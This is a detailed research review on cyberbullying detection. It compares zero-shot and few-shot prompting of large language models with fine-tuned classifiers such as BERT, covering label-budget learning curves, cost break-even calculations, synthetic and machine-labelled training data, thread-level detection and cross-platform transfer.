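The trained models in these comparisons learned from between 600 and 35,000 labelled posts, and those with more labels tended to do better relative to prompting. A platform choosing between the two approaches needs to know how many posts people must label before a fine-tuned model performs as well as a prompted one.

### Reading the answer off a learning curve

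A learning curve plots a model's score against the number of labelled posts used to train it. If $f(n)$ is the score of a fine-tuned model with $n$ labelled posts and $s$ is the score of a prompted one, the prompt is worth

$$n^* = \min\{n : f(n) \ge s\}$$

labelled posts. A single comparison at full training size cannot reveal this number. If a BERT trained on 30,000 posts beats a prompt by 10 points, it may have overtaken the prompt at 300 posts or at 20,000. At 120 posts an hour, the prompt would save one annotator an afternoon in the first case and a month in the second.

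Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, point out that most studies test only the two extremes of training data. Small models do better than large ones when they train on the whole dataset, and worse when they train on the same 4 to 32 examples that go into the prompt. Pecher and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on amounts between these extremes for eight general tasks, and compared them with six generative models, including GPT-4o mini. To match the best zero-shot prompt, fine-tuning needed 30 to 40 labelled examples on tasks with four to fourteen classes, about 350 on three two-class tasks, and 4,250 on yes-or-no questions about a passage.

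These are averages over many training runs, and a single run can be unlucky. The researchers therefore also looked for the point at which

$$\text{mean}_{\text{tuned}} - \text{sd}_{\text{tuned}} > \text{mean}_{\text{prompt}} + \text{sd}_{\text{prompt}}$$

where sd is the standard deviation between runs. This raised the requirement on the two-class tasks to between 500 and 6,000 labels.

### Ten role-played chats

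Kazemi and a team at Dublin City University have published one of the few learning curves for cyberbullying. They used WhatsApp chats in which groups of about ten pre-teens acted out bullying, starting from one of four situations, with a victim, two bullies and supporters on both sides. Experts had labelled the messages by type of abuse, and the team merged all the types into one "harmful" class, which makes up 30.3% of the messages. They used 1,314 messages for training, 439 for validation (deciding when to stop training) and 439 for testing.

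They trained BERT at least 65 times on each amount of data and averaged the results. The validation set shrank along with the training set, so the second column of the table includes the posts in both.

| Share of the data | Labels used (training + validation) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 263 + 88 = 351 | 73.7% | 67.7% |
| 50% | 657 + 220 = 877 | 79.4% | 74.5% |
| 80% | 1,051 + 351 = 1,402 | 80.4% | 75.8% |
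| 100% | 1,314 + 439 = 1,753 | 81.5% | 77.0% |

Most of the improvement comes early. Going from 351 to 877 labels adds almost six points of accuracy, and doubling that number adds about two more.

The team also prompted three models from around the start of 2025 to judge each message on its own, with annotation guidelines in the prompt. The values in the last column of the next table are linear interpolations between the points of BERT's curve.

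| Prompted model | Test accuracy | Labels BERT needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.1% | more than 1,753 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | about 1,400 |
| Grok 2 | 78.6% | about 800 |

GPT-4o's score is higher than BERT's at the end of the curve. If BERT's accuracy kept rising by 2.1 points with each doubling of the training data, BERT would need about 2,200 training messages to match GPT-4o, or nearly 3,000 labelled messages including the validation set. The curve could flatten before then.

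These equivalents are much less precise than they look. GPT-4o's lead over the fully trained BERT is 1.6 points, or seven messages out of 439. By McNemar's test, a difference of seven is significant only if the two models classify no more than 12 messages differently. Each got more than 70 wrong, and two such different models are very unlikely to have made nearly all the same mistakes, so the lead could easily be due to chance. For Llama, the confidence interval runs from 76% to 84%, equivalent to anything from about 600 labels to more than the whole dataset. The real uncertainty is somewhat smaller because both models were tested on the same messages, but when the curve is flat, a small error in the score still produces a large error in the number of labels.

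BERT was almost certainly trained on messages from the same chats it was tested on, which probably also gave it an advantage it would not have on a new chat. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 2,192 messages come from only ten conversations. The training, validation and test sets each contain exactly 30.3% harmful messages, which would be very hard to achieve by assigning whole conversations to one set or another. Messages from the same chat share participants and quarrels, so splitting by conversation would probably lower BERT's curve and raise the number of labels each prompt can replace. However, the chats are public, so the prompted models may have seen some of them in training.

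### Do guidelines help?

The guidelines came from the framework that Van Hee and others wrote for human annotators in 2015, and describe categories such as threats, insults, exclusion and defamation in one line each. The results below are for the 439 validation messages, which were also used to develop the prompts.

| Prompted model | Without guidelines | With guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 85.6% |
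| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.0% | 82.9% |
| Grok 2 | 75.9% | 81.3% |

Llama's gain of four messages could be chance. Grok's gain is 24 messages, but the guidelines may not be the cause. In the paper's appendix, the prompt with guidelines also includes instructions to think step by step and to finish with a label and a confidence score in a fixed format. The prompt without them ends with the word "Reasoning". Grok may have benefited from the clearer format. Adding only the guidelines to the plain prompt would show whether they caused the gain.

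GPT-4o gained nothing, probably because the guidelines list things that almost anyone would call harmful, so a capable model has little to learn from them. They might help far more on the Kaggle tweets, whose labels are harder to guess.

### The labels behind a zero-shot score

The Dublin prompts contain no labelled examples, but the team used labelled posts to develop them. They started with a simple prompt and improved it over several rounds by checking its output on the development set. They also used the 439 labels in that set to compare the two versions of each prompt.

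Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, argue that labels used to choose a prompt should count towards a method's total. They call few-shot learning "tuned" if researchers used a large labelled set to choose the prompt or settings, and "true" if they used only the few examples the method officially needs. Anyone with several hundred labels for choosing a prompt could have trained a classifier on them instead, so researchers should compare a tuned method with a classifier that gets the same total number of labels.

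Perez and colleagues tested how much the extra labels matter by giving nine models, from small versions of GPT-2 up to GPT-3, five examples each and about a dozen candidate prompts per task. The models had to complete factual statements. One way to choose a prompt with five examples is cross-validation, which puts four examples in the prompt, checks how well the model predicts the answer to the fifth, and repeats until each example has been left out once. Prompts chosen this way were 5 to 7 points less accurate than those chosen with extra labelled data. Their improvement over an average prompt was only 20 to 40% of the best prompt's improvement.

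Newer models follow instructions much better, but the choice of examples can still change their scores a great deal. In *SMARTER* (2025), GPT-5-chat sorted implicit hate speech into six types with 16 examples per class in the prompt. Over three random draws of examples, its macro-F1 ranged from 0.29 to 0.51, with a mean of 0.40. A researcher who reported only the best draw would overstate the expected score by 11 points, and would need a separate labelled set to choose a draw for new posts.

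Retrieval uses even more labels and does not always improve results. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) retrieved up to six similar training posts for each test post, but the examples improved toxicity detection for only one of the four models, GPT-4o, and fine-tuned models still performed better on that task.

Under the rule that Perez and colleagues propose, GPT-4o's prompt in the Dublin study counts as using 439 development labels. According to BERT's curve, it would score about 75% with 439 labels divided between training and validation, against 83.1% for GPT-4o. The 8-point gap is about 36 messages and would be statistically significant even if the two models never made the same mistake. Prompting therefore still has a clear advantage when the development labels are counted, and this advantage is more reliable than GPT-4o's seven-message lead over the fully trained BERT.

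All three prompted models scored about 2.5 points lower on the test set than on the development set, while BERT scored slightly higher. Fitting the prompts to the development messages would explain this pattern. But a drop of that size is also within sampling error for two sets of 439 messages each, and the three drops are not independent because the models judged the same messages.

The test set needs labels too, whichever method is used. Suppose a platform wants to measure a recall of about 84% to within five points. It needs

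$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.84 \times 0.16}{0.05^2} \approx 207$$

harmful posts. If 5% of posts are harmful, finding that many in a random sample means labelling about 4,100 posts, more than twice as many as BERT needed for training and validation. Prompting can remove the training labels from the bill, but a platform that wants to know how well the prompt works may find that most of the labelling remains.

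### Letting a language model label the training data

The Dublin team's industry partner wants to build child-protection software into smartphones, and a model such as GPT-4o is too large for that. The team therefore tried using language models to produce training data for BERT. In one experiment, they kept the real messages but replaced the human training and validation labels with labels from a prompted model. In another, they trained BERT on entire chats that the model had written and labelled. The test messages and their labels always came from people.

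A program that always answers "harmless" is right on 69.7% of the test messages, so the useful part of an accuracy $a$ is what it adds to that. The share of the gain from human data that each alternative recovers is

$$\frac{a - 69.7}{81.5 - 69.7}$$

| Training data for BERT | Accuracy | Share of the gain | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always "harmless") | 69.7% | 0% | 41% |
| Real chats, human labels | 81.5% | 100% | 77.0% |
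| Real chats, Llama labels | 79.1% | 80% | 73.5% |
| Real chats, GPT-4o labels | 77.9% | 69% | 70.2% |
| Real chats, Grok labels | 75.2% | 47% | 72.1% |
| Llama chats, double size | 75.8% | 52% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o chats, double size | 70.4% | 6% | 45.2% |
| Grok chats, double size | 54.2% | below zero | 53.7% |

Labelling real messages with Llama works well. BERT trained on 1,753 of these labels scored 79.1%, only 1.3 points behind Llama itself, despite being hundreds of times smaller. On the learning curve, that score corresponds to about 850 human labels, so each Llama label was worth roughly half a human one. With only 20% of the data, BERT scored 73.7% with either Llama's labels or human ones. The gap between the two grew with the dataset, perhaps because the shortage of data limits BERT more than label errors do when there are few messages.

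GPT-4o's labels match the human labels more often than Llama's do, but BERT performs worse when trained on GPT-4o's labels than on Llama's, possibly because GPT-4o labels too few messages as harmful. BERT trained on GPT-4o's labels has higher accuracy but lower macro-F1 than BERT trained on Grok's, which is typical of a classifier that misses much of the rare class. Repeating the harmful messages in the GPT-4o-labelled training data raised BERT's macro-F1 by 2.3 points, which fits this explanation.

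When Llama returned no label for a message, the team dropped that message from training. Treating these messages as harmless instead would have lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 77.6%, a larger change than the difference between using Llama's labels and using GPT-4o's.

Machine labels have had similar success in media bias detection. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a study in which three language models voted on 48,330 labels, and classifiers trained on those labels matched classifiers trained on human ones.

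BERT did much worse when trained on wholly synthetic chats. The best result, 75.8%, recovers only about half of the gain that real data, at 81.5%, gives over doing nothing, though Kazemi's abstract describes the two results as close. Measured by macro-F1, the share is higher, about 70%, but 3,500 synthetic messages still trained BERT slightly less well than 351 real ones with human labels. BERT learned almost nothing from GPT-4o's chats. When trained on Grok's chats, it misclassified nearly half of the messages, but its macro-F1 was higher than with GPT-4o's chats because it did catch some of the harmful messages.

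The 2026 follow-up compared 40 chats from each of the three models with the real chats, and suggests why the models differ so much. Three annotators read short extracts without knowing their source. By majority vote, they found bullying in all the extracts from the real, Llama and Grok chats, but in only two-thirds of those from GPT-4o. The bullies in Grok's chats used about four times as much profanity as the real ones, while those in Llama's were close to the real level. GPT-4o's chats therefore give a classifier too few examples of abuse, and training on Grok's may tune it to more abuse than real chats contain.

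Even Llama's result probably overstates the value of synthetic data. The prompts described the same four situations that the pre-teens had acted out, and the team matched the number of messages for each situation to the real data. The synthetic chats therefore covered the same subjects as the test, including boys' ballet. A developer building a classifier for future school quarrels cannot know their subjects in advance. BERT also often scored over 90% on synthetic validation messages and below 83% on real ones, so a developer with only synthetic data would greatly overestimate the classifier's accuracy.

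### Training that needs fewer labels

The number of labelled posts a prompt can replace, $n^*$, depends on the training method it is compared with. Ordinary fine-tuning of BERT uses a few dozen labels inefficiently. A more efficient method would reach the same performance with fewer labels, which would lower $n^*$.

SetFit, which Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts*, gets more training examples from the same labels by pairing posts. It starts from a small model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Training moves two posts' lists closer together if the posts share a label and further apart if they don't. A simple classifier then learns to assign labels from the adjusted numbers. $K$ labelled posts form $K(K-1)/2$ possible pairs, so 16 posts provide up to 120 training examples.

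SetFit averaged 62.3 across five general tasks with eight labels per class, while ordinary fine-tuning of a model three times its size averaged 43.0. SetFit's advantage shrank with 64 labels per class, where the scores were 75.3 and 69.7. Ordinary fine-tuning on the full datasets reached 84.8.

Prompts can also make training itself more efficient. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, fine-tuned RoBERTa in two ways. One used a new output layer, as in the usual BERT classifier. The other turned the task into a sentence with a gap and trained the model to fill the gap with a word such as "yes" or "no". They measured the benefit as the average horizontal distance between the two learning curves:

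$$\frac{1}{y_2-y_1}\int_{y_1}^{y_2}\left[n_{\text{layer}}(y) - n_{\text{prompt}}(y)\right]dy$$

Here $n(y)$ is the number of labels each method needs to reach accuracy $y$, and $y_1$ to $y_2$ is the range both curves cover. Prompting saved about 280 labels on one task, 750 on another and 3,500 on a third, but on a fourth it needed 424 more. These figures are the labels a prompt saves when the model is still trained, so they should not be read as the value of zero-shot prompting.

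Choosing which posts to label can save more than either method. Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, tested active learning on personal attacks on Wikipedia and abusive tweets. They trained a small RoBERTa on 20 posts, let it pick the next 50 to label, retrained it and repeated the process. From the unlabelled posts it picked those about which it was least certain:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \max_k p(k \mid x)$$

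With 170 to 300 labels, the model reached 90% of the macro-F1 it got from training on all 20,000 posts. When only 5% of the Wikipedia comments were abusive, up to 2,000 chosen labels gave a better result than all 20,000 (0.855 against 0.807), because the procedure kept picking abusive comments, which balanced the training data. Kirk and colleagues warn that both datasets contain mostly explicit abuse, which is easier to learn than sarcasm or exclusion. Their label counts also exclude the 5,000 labelled posts in each test set.

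Labels from other datasets can help too. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on several hate-speech datasets generally scored higher on a dataset left out of training than it had zero-shot beforehand. A platform with no labels of its own could start from such a model.

*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, October 2026) has the most recent learning curves. It compares trained models with Jev, a commercial model released that September. Jev needs no training examples and returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. Its macro-F1 was 0.514 on HateXplain, a dataset of hateful, offensive and normal posts. DeBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, overtook Jev with between 100 and 250 labels and reached 0.703 with all 15,330 labels. Qwen3.5-4B, a small generative model trained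 with QLoRA (LoRA on a compressed copy of the model), was seven points ahead of Jev with 100 labels. Even a classifier that only counts words and word pairs overtook Jev with between 500 and 1,000 labels.

Iqbal and colleagues first chose their training settings using a separate development set of 1,921 labelled posts that did not count towards the label budgets, a practice Perez and colleagues criticize. They therefore repeated the experiment, using a fifth of each label budget to choose the settings instead. On HateXplain, all three trained models overtook Jev at the same budgets as before.

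On a task with 150 kinds of request to a digital assistant, by contrast, DeBERTa was not clearly ahead of Jev even with nearly 15,000 labels. This seems to contradict Pecher and colleagues, who found that tasks with more classes needed fewer labels. The number of classes is probably a poor guide to how many labels are needed in both cases. Jev scored 0.978 on the assistant requests without any training, which left DeBERTa almost no room to score higher, but only 0.514 on HateXplain.

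For cyberbullying detection, the number of labels a prompt can replace could fall at either end of this range, depending on how the posts are labelled. The Dublin chats use "harmful" in roughly the sense a general model would, and prompts could replace 800 labels or more. On CHNCI, a BERT trained on 1,600 comments still performed worse than zero-shot Qwen. The Kaggle tweets follow unusual labelling conventions, so a classifier trained on a few hundred of them might beat a zero-shot prompt, though nobody seems to have published that learning curve. The gains in the Surrey study suggest that adding a few examples to the prompt would make it harder to beat.

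### When each option is cheaper

Labels are a one-off expense, while a prompted model costs money for every message. Let $L$ be the number of extra labels that training needs, $c_L$ the cost of a label, $c_P$ the cost of classifying a message with a prompt and $c_B$ the cost with BERT. Leaving aside the engineers' time, prompting is cheaper as long as the number of messages is below

$$m^* = \frac{L\,c_L}{c_P - c_B}$$

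The Dublin study's 1,314 training messages can serve as an example, assuming that both options need the development and test labels. If three annotators label every message, each at 120 messages an hour and $20 an hour, labelling costs $0.50 per message, or $657 for the training set. The prompted model is assumed to cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, though a real decision should use current prices. A prompt with guidelines and a message might take 300 tokens and a short explanation 150, so each message would cost about $0.001 to classify. If BERT's running cost is negligible, prompting costs as much as labelling the training set after about 630,000 messages. Asking for a one-word answer instead of an explanation raises that number to about 2 million.

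A researcher who wants to classify 50,000 comments once would pay about $50 for prompting, so training a model isn't worthwhile. A school service that checks 25,000 messages a day would break even on training in 25 days with explanations, or in about 80 days without. A platform with 10 million messages a day would break even within hours, and continuing to prompt would cost it thousands of dollars a day. If every rule change requires a new training set, prompting stays cheaper at these prices as long as fewer than 630,000 messages arrive between changes.

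Filtering messages with a small classifier before prompting a larger model, as OpenAI does, can cost much less than prompting alone. If a BERT classifier passes on only the most suspicious 5% of messages, the cost of prompting falls by 95%. But the larger model can't catch bullying that BERT filters out. If BERT passes on 95% of the bullying and the larger model detects 84% of the bullying it receives, together they catch about 80%.

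At the assumed prices, having a language model label all 1,753 training and validation messages would cost about $2, compared with nearly $900 for three human annotators. In the Dublin study, replacing human labels with machine labels reduced BERT's accuracy by 2.4 points. Machine labelling also spares annotators from reading abuse, which Kirk and colleagues describe as a risk to their mental health, although someone still has to read and label the test messages.

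On a child's phone, memory matters more than the price per message. BERT's 110 million parameters take up about 440 MB at four bytes each, or 110 MB at one byte. Llama 3.3 70B needs about 35 GB even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, far more than a phone can hold. It would have to run on a server, so the child's private messages would leave the phone and the software would stop working without a connection. Kazemi's team prefers BERT for this reason and considers a loss of 1.6 points acceptable, but did not measure speed, memory or battery use on a phone.

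A small generative model could be a compromise. Qwen3.5-4B needed fewer labels than DeBERTa to overtake Jev on HateXplain, and at half a byte per parameter, a model of its size takes up about 2 GB, which a recent phone may be able to hold. It would still need far more computation per message than BERT, and checking every incoming message might drain the phone's battery. Testing both models on the Dublin chats, on the same phone and with 100 to 400 labels, would show whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra computation and battery use.

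## From single posts to bullying: conversations, repetition and new platforms

Nearly all comparisons between prompted and trained models use isolated posts, and most test the trained model on the same collection it was trained on. A good score on such a test shows that a model can detect hurtful posts of a familiar kind, but not that it can distinguish bullying from a quarrel or that it would work on a new platform.

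### Five criteria for bullying

Ziems, Vigfusson and Morstatter (2020), in *Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced*, split cyberbullying into five criteria and tested how well a classifier could predict each. They started with 280,301 English tweets that mentioned another user and kept the 9,803 that an existing classifier had marked as aggressive. Three crowdworkers labelled each of the 6,897 tweets that were still online, and the majority decided. The workers saw the reply thread and up to 15 recent tweets in which the author had mentioned the same people. They used these definitions:

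- **Aggression:** the tweet contains an insulting, threatening or otherwise hostile phrase, whatever the author meant by it.
- **Repetition:** the target has received at least two aggressive messages, from the author or from others in the thread.
- **Harmful intent:** the author wants to distress the target or damage their image, and the target does not respond as if to a joke.
- **Visibility:** someone other than the target has liked, shared or answered one of the author's messages.
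- **Power imbalance:** there is strong evidence that the author or the target is more powerful, for example through fame, authority or the support of peers.

Ziems and colleagues dropped tweets with no thread or no identifiable target, which left 5,537. They trained simple classifiers on the text alone and on the text plus social data, such as follower counts and earlier messages. The "flag everything" column is calculated from the share of tweets that met each criterion.

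| Criterion | Share of tweets | Agreement (kappa) | F1, text only | F1, flag everything | F1, text and social data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 74.8% | 0.23 | 83.5 | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| Repetition | 6.6% | 0.18 | 9.4 | 12.4 | 28.7 |
| Harmful intent | 16.1% | 0.42 | 46.7 | 27.7 | 53.8 |
| Visibility | 30.1% | 0.51 | 25.5 | 46.3 | 45.5 |
| Target more powerful | 34.3% | 0.37 | 47.0 | 51.1 | 73.9 |
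| Author more powerful | 3.1% | 0.10 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 14.0 |

Ziems and colleagues conclude that text is enough to detect aggression but not the other criteria. The score of 83.5 is weak support for the claim about aggression, because flagging every tweet would score 85.6. The text classifier beat this baseline only on harmful intent, though it picked up faint signals for other criteria. For example, when it flagged a tweet for repetition, it was right 13.4% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance.

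Social data helped most with power, mainly because celebrities have many followers. It also helped with intent. Users who sent harmful tweets tended to message the target often and get few replies, while users who tweeted about similar things were less likely to mean harm, which is consistent with friends joking. A current language model would interpret a tweet's text far better than these classifiers, but the text doesn't include follower counts or earlier messages. A researcher could add this information to the prompt, though nobody seems to have published a test of this on bullying.

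The workers also judged, by their own intuition, whether each tweet was cyberbullying. The paper's results table gives the share as 0.7% of all the tweets, but its text gives it as 10.5% of the aggressive ones, or about 8% of all the tweets. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with the reported correlation of 0.68 between bullying and harmful intent. If a share $p$ of tweets has one label and a larger share $q$ has another, the correlation between the two labels cannot exceed

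$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}}$$

With shares of 0.7% and 16.1%, the highest possible correlation is 0.19. With 8% instead of 0.7%, it is about 0.67, close to the reported figure. Bullying was also more common in a separate sample of 222 unfiltered tweets (2.7%) than 0.7%, even though the filter should have raised the share in the filtered tweets. The 8% figure is therefore more likely to be right, unless the correlation was calculated from individual workers' answers.

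Either figure is a problem for tests on isolated posts. If a perfect detector of aggression were used to flag bullying, only 10.5% of its flags would be correct under the higher figure, and less than 1% under the lower one. The workers also hardly agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.18), even though they could see the thread.

### Judging a whole thread

In session-level detection, a model classifies a post and the comments under it as a single unit. Yi and Zubiaga recommend this because repetition is only visible across a series of comments, which also makes a power imbalance easier to see. The Vine collection they describe includes only videos with at least 15 comments, so that annotators had enough context to judge both.

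Classifying each comment and calling the thread bullying if any comment is flagged would not work. With a false-positive rate $f$ and $m$ harmless comments, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-f)^m$$

if the errors are independent. With the 3.8% that GPT-4.1 had on YouTube and 58 comments, this is 89%. A program could instead require several flagged comments, which brings in repetition, but it would still have to check that they were aimed at the same person.

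Scores for threads and for single posts are not comparable. In 2020, some of the researchers behind the ASKfm collection put Formspring posts in groups of up to five and labelled a group as bullying if any post in it was. F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.76. But 43% of the groups were labelled as bullying, so flagging every group would score 0.60, compared with about 0.11 for flagging every post. The models trained on larger units also relied less on profanity, which made up 11% of the 500 most important words and phrases, compared with 42% in the models trained on single ASKfm and Formspring posts.

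In *SCCD*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a generative model with fine-tuned encoders on whole threads. They collected 677 threads from the Chinese network Weibo and used 70% of them for training. Annotators judged 52.3% of the threads to be bullying. They gave GPT-4o each thread's post and its five most-liked comments. The paper's description mentions no labelled examples, so the prompt was probably zero-shot. Micro-F1 equals accuracy here.

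| Model | Input | Precision | Recall | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Post and five most-liked comments | 91.4 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4o | Post and five random comments | 92.0 | 78.6 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o | Post only | 90.4 | 64.5 | 77.9 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Thread, shortened to fit | 91.9 | 83.4 | 86.3 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | Thread, shortened to fit | 89.5 | 84.7 | 84.9 |

This is one of the best prompting results for cyberbullying, and the task is closer than most to the definition of cyberbullying. But the test set has only about 203 threads, so GPT-4o's lead over RoBERTa amounts to seven or eight threads, and the confidence interval for its 90% score is 85% to 93%. The models were also given different text. With five random comments, GPT-4o scored slightly below RoBERTa, and Yang and colleagues did not test RoBERTa with the most-liked comments.

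GPT-4o also did surprisingly well without the comments, even though it could not see the bullying in them. It probably classified many threads by their topic. The researchers estimate that over half the threads came from searches for sensitive subjects, such as gender and region, or from well-known bullying incidents.

The thread labels may also be easier to predict than real bullying. An average bullying thread has about 26 abusive comments out of 68, while other threads average 1.3 out of 47. A model could therefore separate many of the threads by counting abusive comments, without considering power or intent. About 40% of the abusive comments attack a group, such as people from a particular region, so some threads may have no individual victim. Before judging a thread, the annotators also saw comment labels, most of them assigned by a language model.

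Yang and colleagues limited GPT-4o to five comments because whole threads were expensive. That reason is weaker now. At an assumed $1 per million tokens and 30 tokens per comment, reading 58 comments once costs about 0.2 cents. A platform that wants to step in early, however, has to judge the thread again as it grows. If the model rereads everything after each of $m$ comments of $t$ tokens, it processes

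$$\frac{t\,m(m+1)}{2}$$

tokens, which is about 51,000 here, or 5 cents. Checking after every tenth comment would cost about a tenth as much.

Zhu and colleagues also use CHNCI to test how well models predict whole bullying incidents, so researchers now have two Chinese resources for work beyond single comments.

### Bullies, victims and bystanders

Insults in a thread can come from people defending the victim as well as from the bully. In *BullyBench*, Verma, Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can label the author of each message as a bully, a victim, an enabler who encourages the bully, or a defender. Twelve Irish teenagers, mostly aged 15 and 16, wrote 553 messages for ten bullying scenarios. They took part one after another, each adding to the earlier participants' messages or rearranging them.

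The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa and GPT-2 Medium, a small generative model from 2019, on other chats. These were French and Italian role-plays translated into English, with or without chats written by Llama 3.3 70B. They also prompted Llama itself with no examples, one example or a few. The few-shot prompt reached a macro-F1 of 0.48, which Verma and colleagues call competitive with the trained models. They give F1 for two of the roles:

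| Role | GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Llama 3.3 70B, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabler | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Victim | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

None of these models could reliably recognize a victim, although the scores are rough estimates because there were only about 25 victim messages. Llama is about 200 times larger than GPT-2 Medium but was no better at spotting enablers. All three models misclassified the same 94 messages, or 17% of the test set. One was a defender's "b1tches ik ur stup!d but like thats so low", which Llama and RoBERTa attributed to a bully. The researchers suspect the main problem is that the models had to judge each message separately.

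Their annotation experiment partly supports this. Annotators who saw five earlier messages instead of two agreed more often, and confused open with veiled aggression 50 times instead of 96. But disagreements over whether a message was an attack or a defence rose from 12 to 19, perhaps because the extra context gave annotators more reasons to disagree about who was in the right.

### What synthetic chats cannot show

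Researchers can rarely get real private chats between children, so some generate synthetic ones. For *SynBullying*, Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 write 40 conversations each, 12,030 messages in total. Every conversation has eleven fictional teenagers: a victim, two bullies, four teenagers who support the victim and four who support the bullies. The messages are in order, and each is marked with its author's role. GPT-4o then labelled every message with the whole conversation as context, so a mild remark could count as harmful if it continued an attack.

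To check these labels, the team had GPT-4o label the WhatsApp role-play chats in the same way, and it matched the experts' labels on 83.3% of the messages. In the team's earlier study, GPT-4o judged messages from these chats one at a time and scored 83 to 86%, so reading the whole conversation brought no visible gain. The two tests used different prompts and versions of GPT-4o, and labelling some 200 messages in one reply may itself cause errors. Still, giving a model a longer input is evidently not enough to make it use the context well.

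The next table shows how well BERT transferred between the role-play and synthetic chats. For tests within the role-play data, the team trained BERT on nine chats and tested it on the tenth.

| Training data | Test data | F1, harmful class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Role-play, unseen chat | 68.2 | 80.7% |
| Llama chats | Role-play | 53.4 | 71.9% |
| Grok chats | Role-play | 50.5 | 57.7% |
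| GPT-4o chats | Role-play | 49.0 | 53.7% |
| Role-play and Llama chats | Role-play, unseen chat | 68.7 | 81.2% |

Flagging every role-play message would give an F1 of 46.5, so BERT learned little from the synthetic chats that helped it classify messages by real children. Adding Llama's chats to the role-play data raised F1 by only half a point. Part of the problem may be that BERT classifies one message at a time. If GPT-4o labels a polite sentence as harmful because of the messages before it, BERT learns to flag polite sentences.

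Role-played bullying seems to provide better training data. The ASKfm researchers trained a simple classifier on a Dutch role-play with 200 adolescents, and it reached an F1 of 0.52 on real ASKfm posts. A classifier trained on ASKfm data reached 0.60.

Synthetic chats have a more basic limit as a test. The prompts always asked for bullying, so the collection contains no ordinary quarrels or teasing among friends and cannot show how often a model would wrongly flag a harmless chat. The same is true of BullyBench and the WhatsApp role-play. Repetition in these chats is also limited to one conversation, and the power imbalance comes from assigned roles, so none of them can show whether a model would detect bullying by a classmate who sends one cutting remark every day for a month.

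Kazemi and colleagues report that 34.5% of the messages in GPT-4o's synthetic chats are harmful, close to the 36.4% in the role-play. This similarity is weak evidence that the synthetic chats are realistic, because the 36.4% is GPT-4o's own count, and experts had labelled only 30.3% of the role-play messages as harmful. A separate toxicity classifier also flagged only 2% of the messages in the synthetic chats, compared with 19% in the role-play.

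### Moving a classifier to new data

The ASKfm researchers also ran the best-known test of how bullying classifiers perform on unfamiliar data. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on each of several collections from sites such as ASKfm, Formspring, MySpace, YouTube and Twitter. Its only input was which words and short phrases occurred in a post. They then tested each version on all the collections. Even the best versions scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower in F1, a drop of 15 to 30%, on collections they had not been trained on. Of the 5,000 words and phrases most strongly linked to bullying, only 3% appeared in every test set.

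They also trained a classifier on rude comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where most insults are between strangers. On average, it detected "bullying" in unfamiliar datasets better than a classifier trained on any single bullying dataset. Only a classifier trained on all the bullying datasets combined did better. This is strong evidence that classifiers score well on these datasets mostly by detecting crude language.

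A fine-tuned BERT should transfer better than a word-based classifier, which treats different insults with the same meaning as unrelated, but its performance can still drop sharply on new data. COLDetector, a Chinese BERT fine-tuned on offensive posts from another dataset, found 39% of the abusive comments in SCCD, compared with 62.5% for a BERT fine-tuned on SCCD. Their precision and recall imply F1 scores of about 0.48 and 0.66, a loss of 27%, although some of that loss must come from the difference between offensive language and bullying. BERT did much better on an unseen role-play chat, where its accuracy of 80.7% was less than a percentage point below its score on randomly split messages. However, that chat came from the same exercise and one of the same four scenarios, so it was not really a new platform.

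Some studies present methods as transferable without testing whether they transfer. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic adversarial neural network for cross-topic cyberbullying detection*, built a network designed to ignore the topic of a comment, and reported a macro-F1 of 0.836 against 0.823 for BERT. But they shuffled 24,520 comments on eleven topics before splitting them, so the models had almost certainly trained on every topic in the test set. Leaving one topic at a time out of training and testing on it would show whether the method works on new topics.

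Results from several languages are also easy to misread, because a new language usually comes with a new dataset. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) separates the two effects. It takes a model trained on one English dataset and tests it on another dataset with posts in English, French and Arabic. For French, the total loss can be written as

$$\underbrace{(s_{\text{old, English}}-s_{\text{new, English}})}_{\text{dataset}}+\underbrace{(s_{\text{new, English}}-s_{\text{new, French}})}_{\text{language}}$$

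where $s$ is the score on each part. The paper calls this "zero-shot transfer", which means that the trained model gets no further training on the new data. It has nothing to do with zero-shot prompting.

### Is prompting better on an unfamiliar platform?

Prompting should have its greatest advantage on unfamiliar data. A fine-tuned classifier learns the vocabulary and labelling conventions of its training set, which may not suit another platform. A prompted model is not fitted to such a set, and a moderator can describe the new platform's rules in the prompt. On the five-class Kaggle tweets, BERT had an accuracy of 0.94 and Claude 3 Sonnet 0.78. If BERT lost 15 to 30% of its accuracy on a new platform, as the older classifiers did, it would score between 0.66 and 0.80 and could lose its lead.

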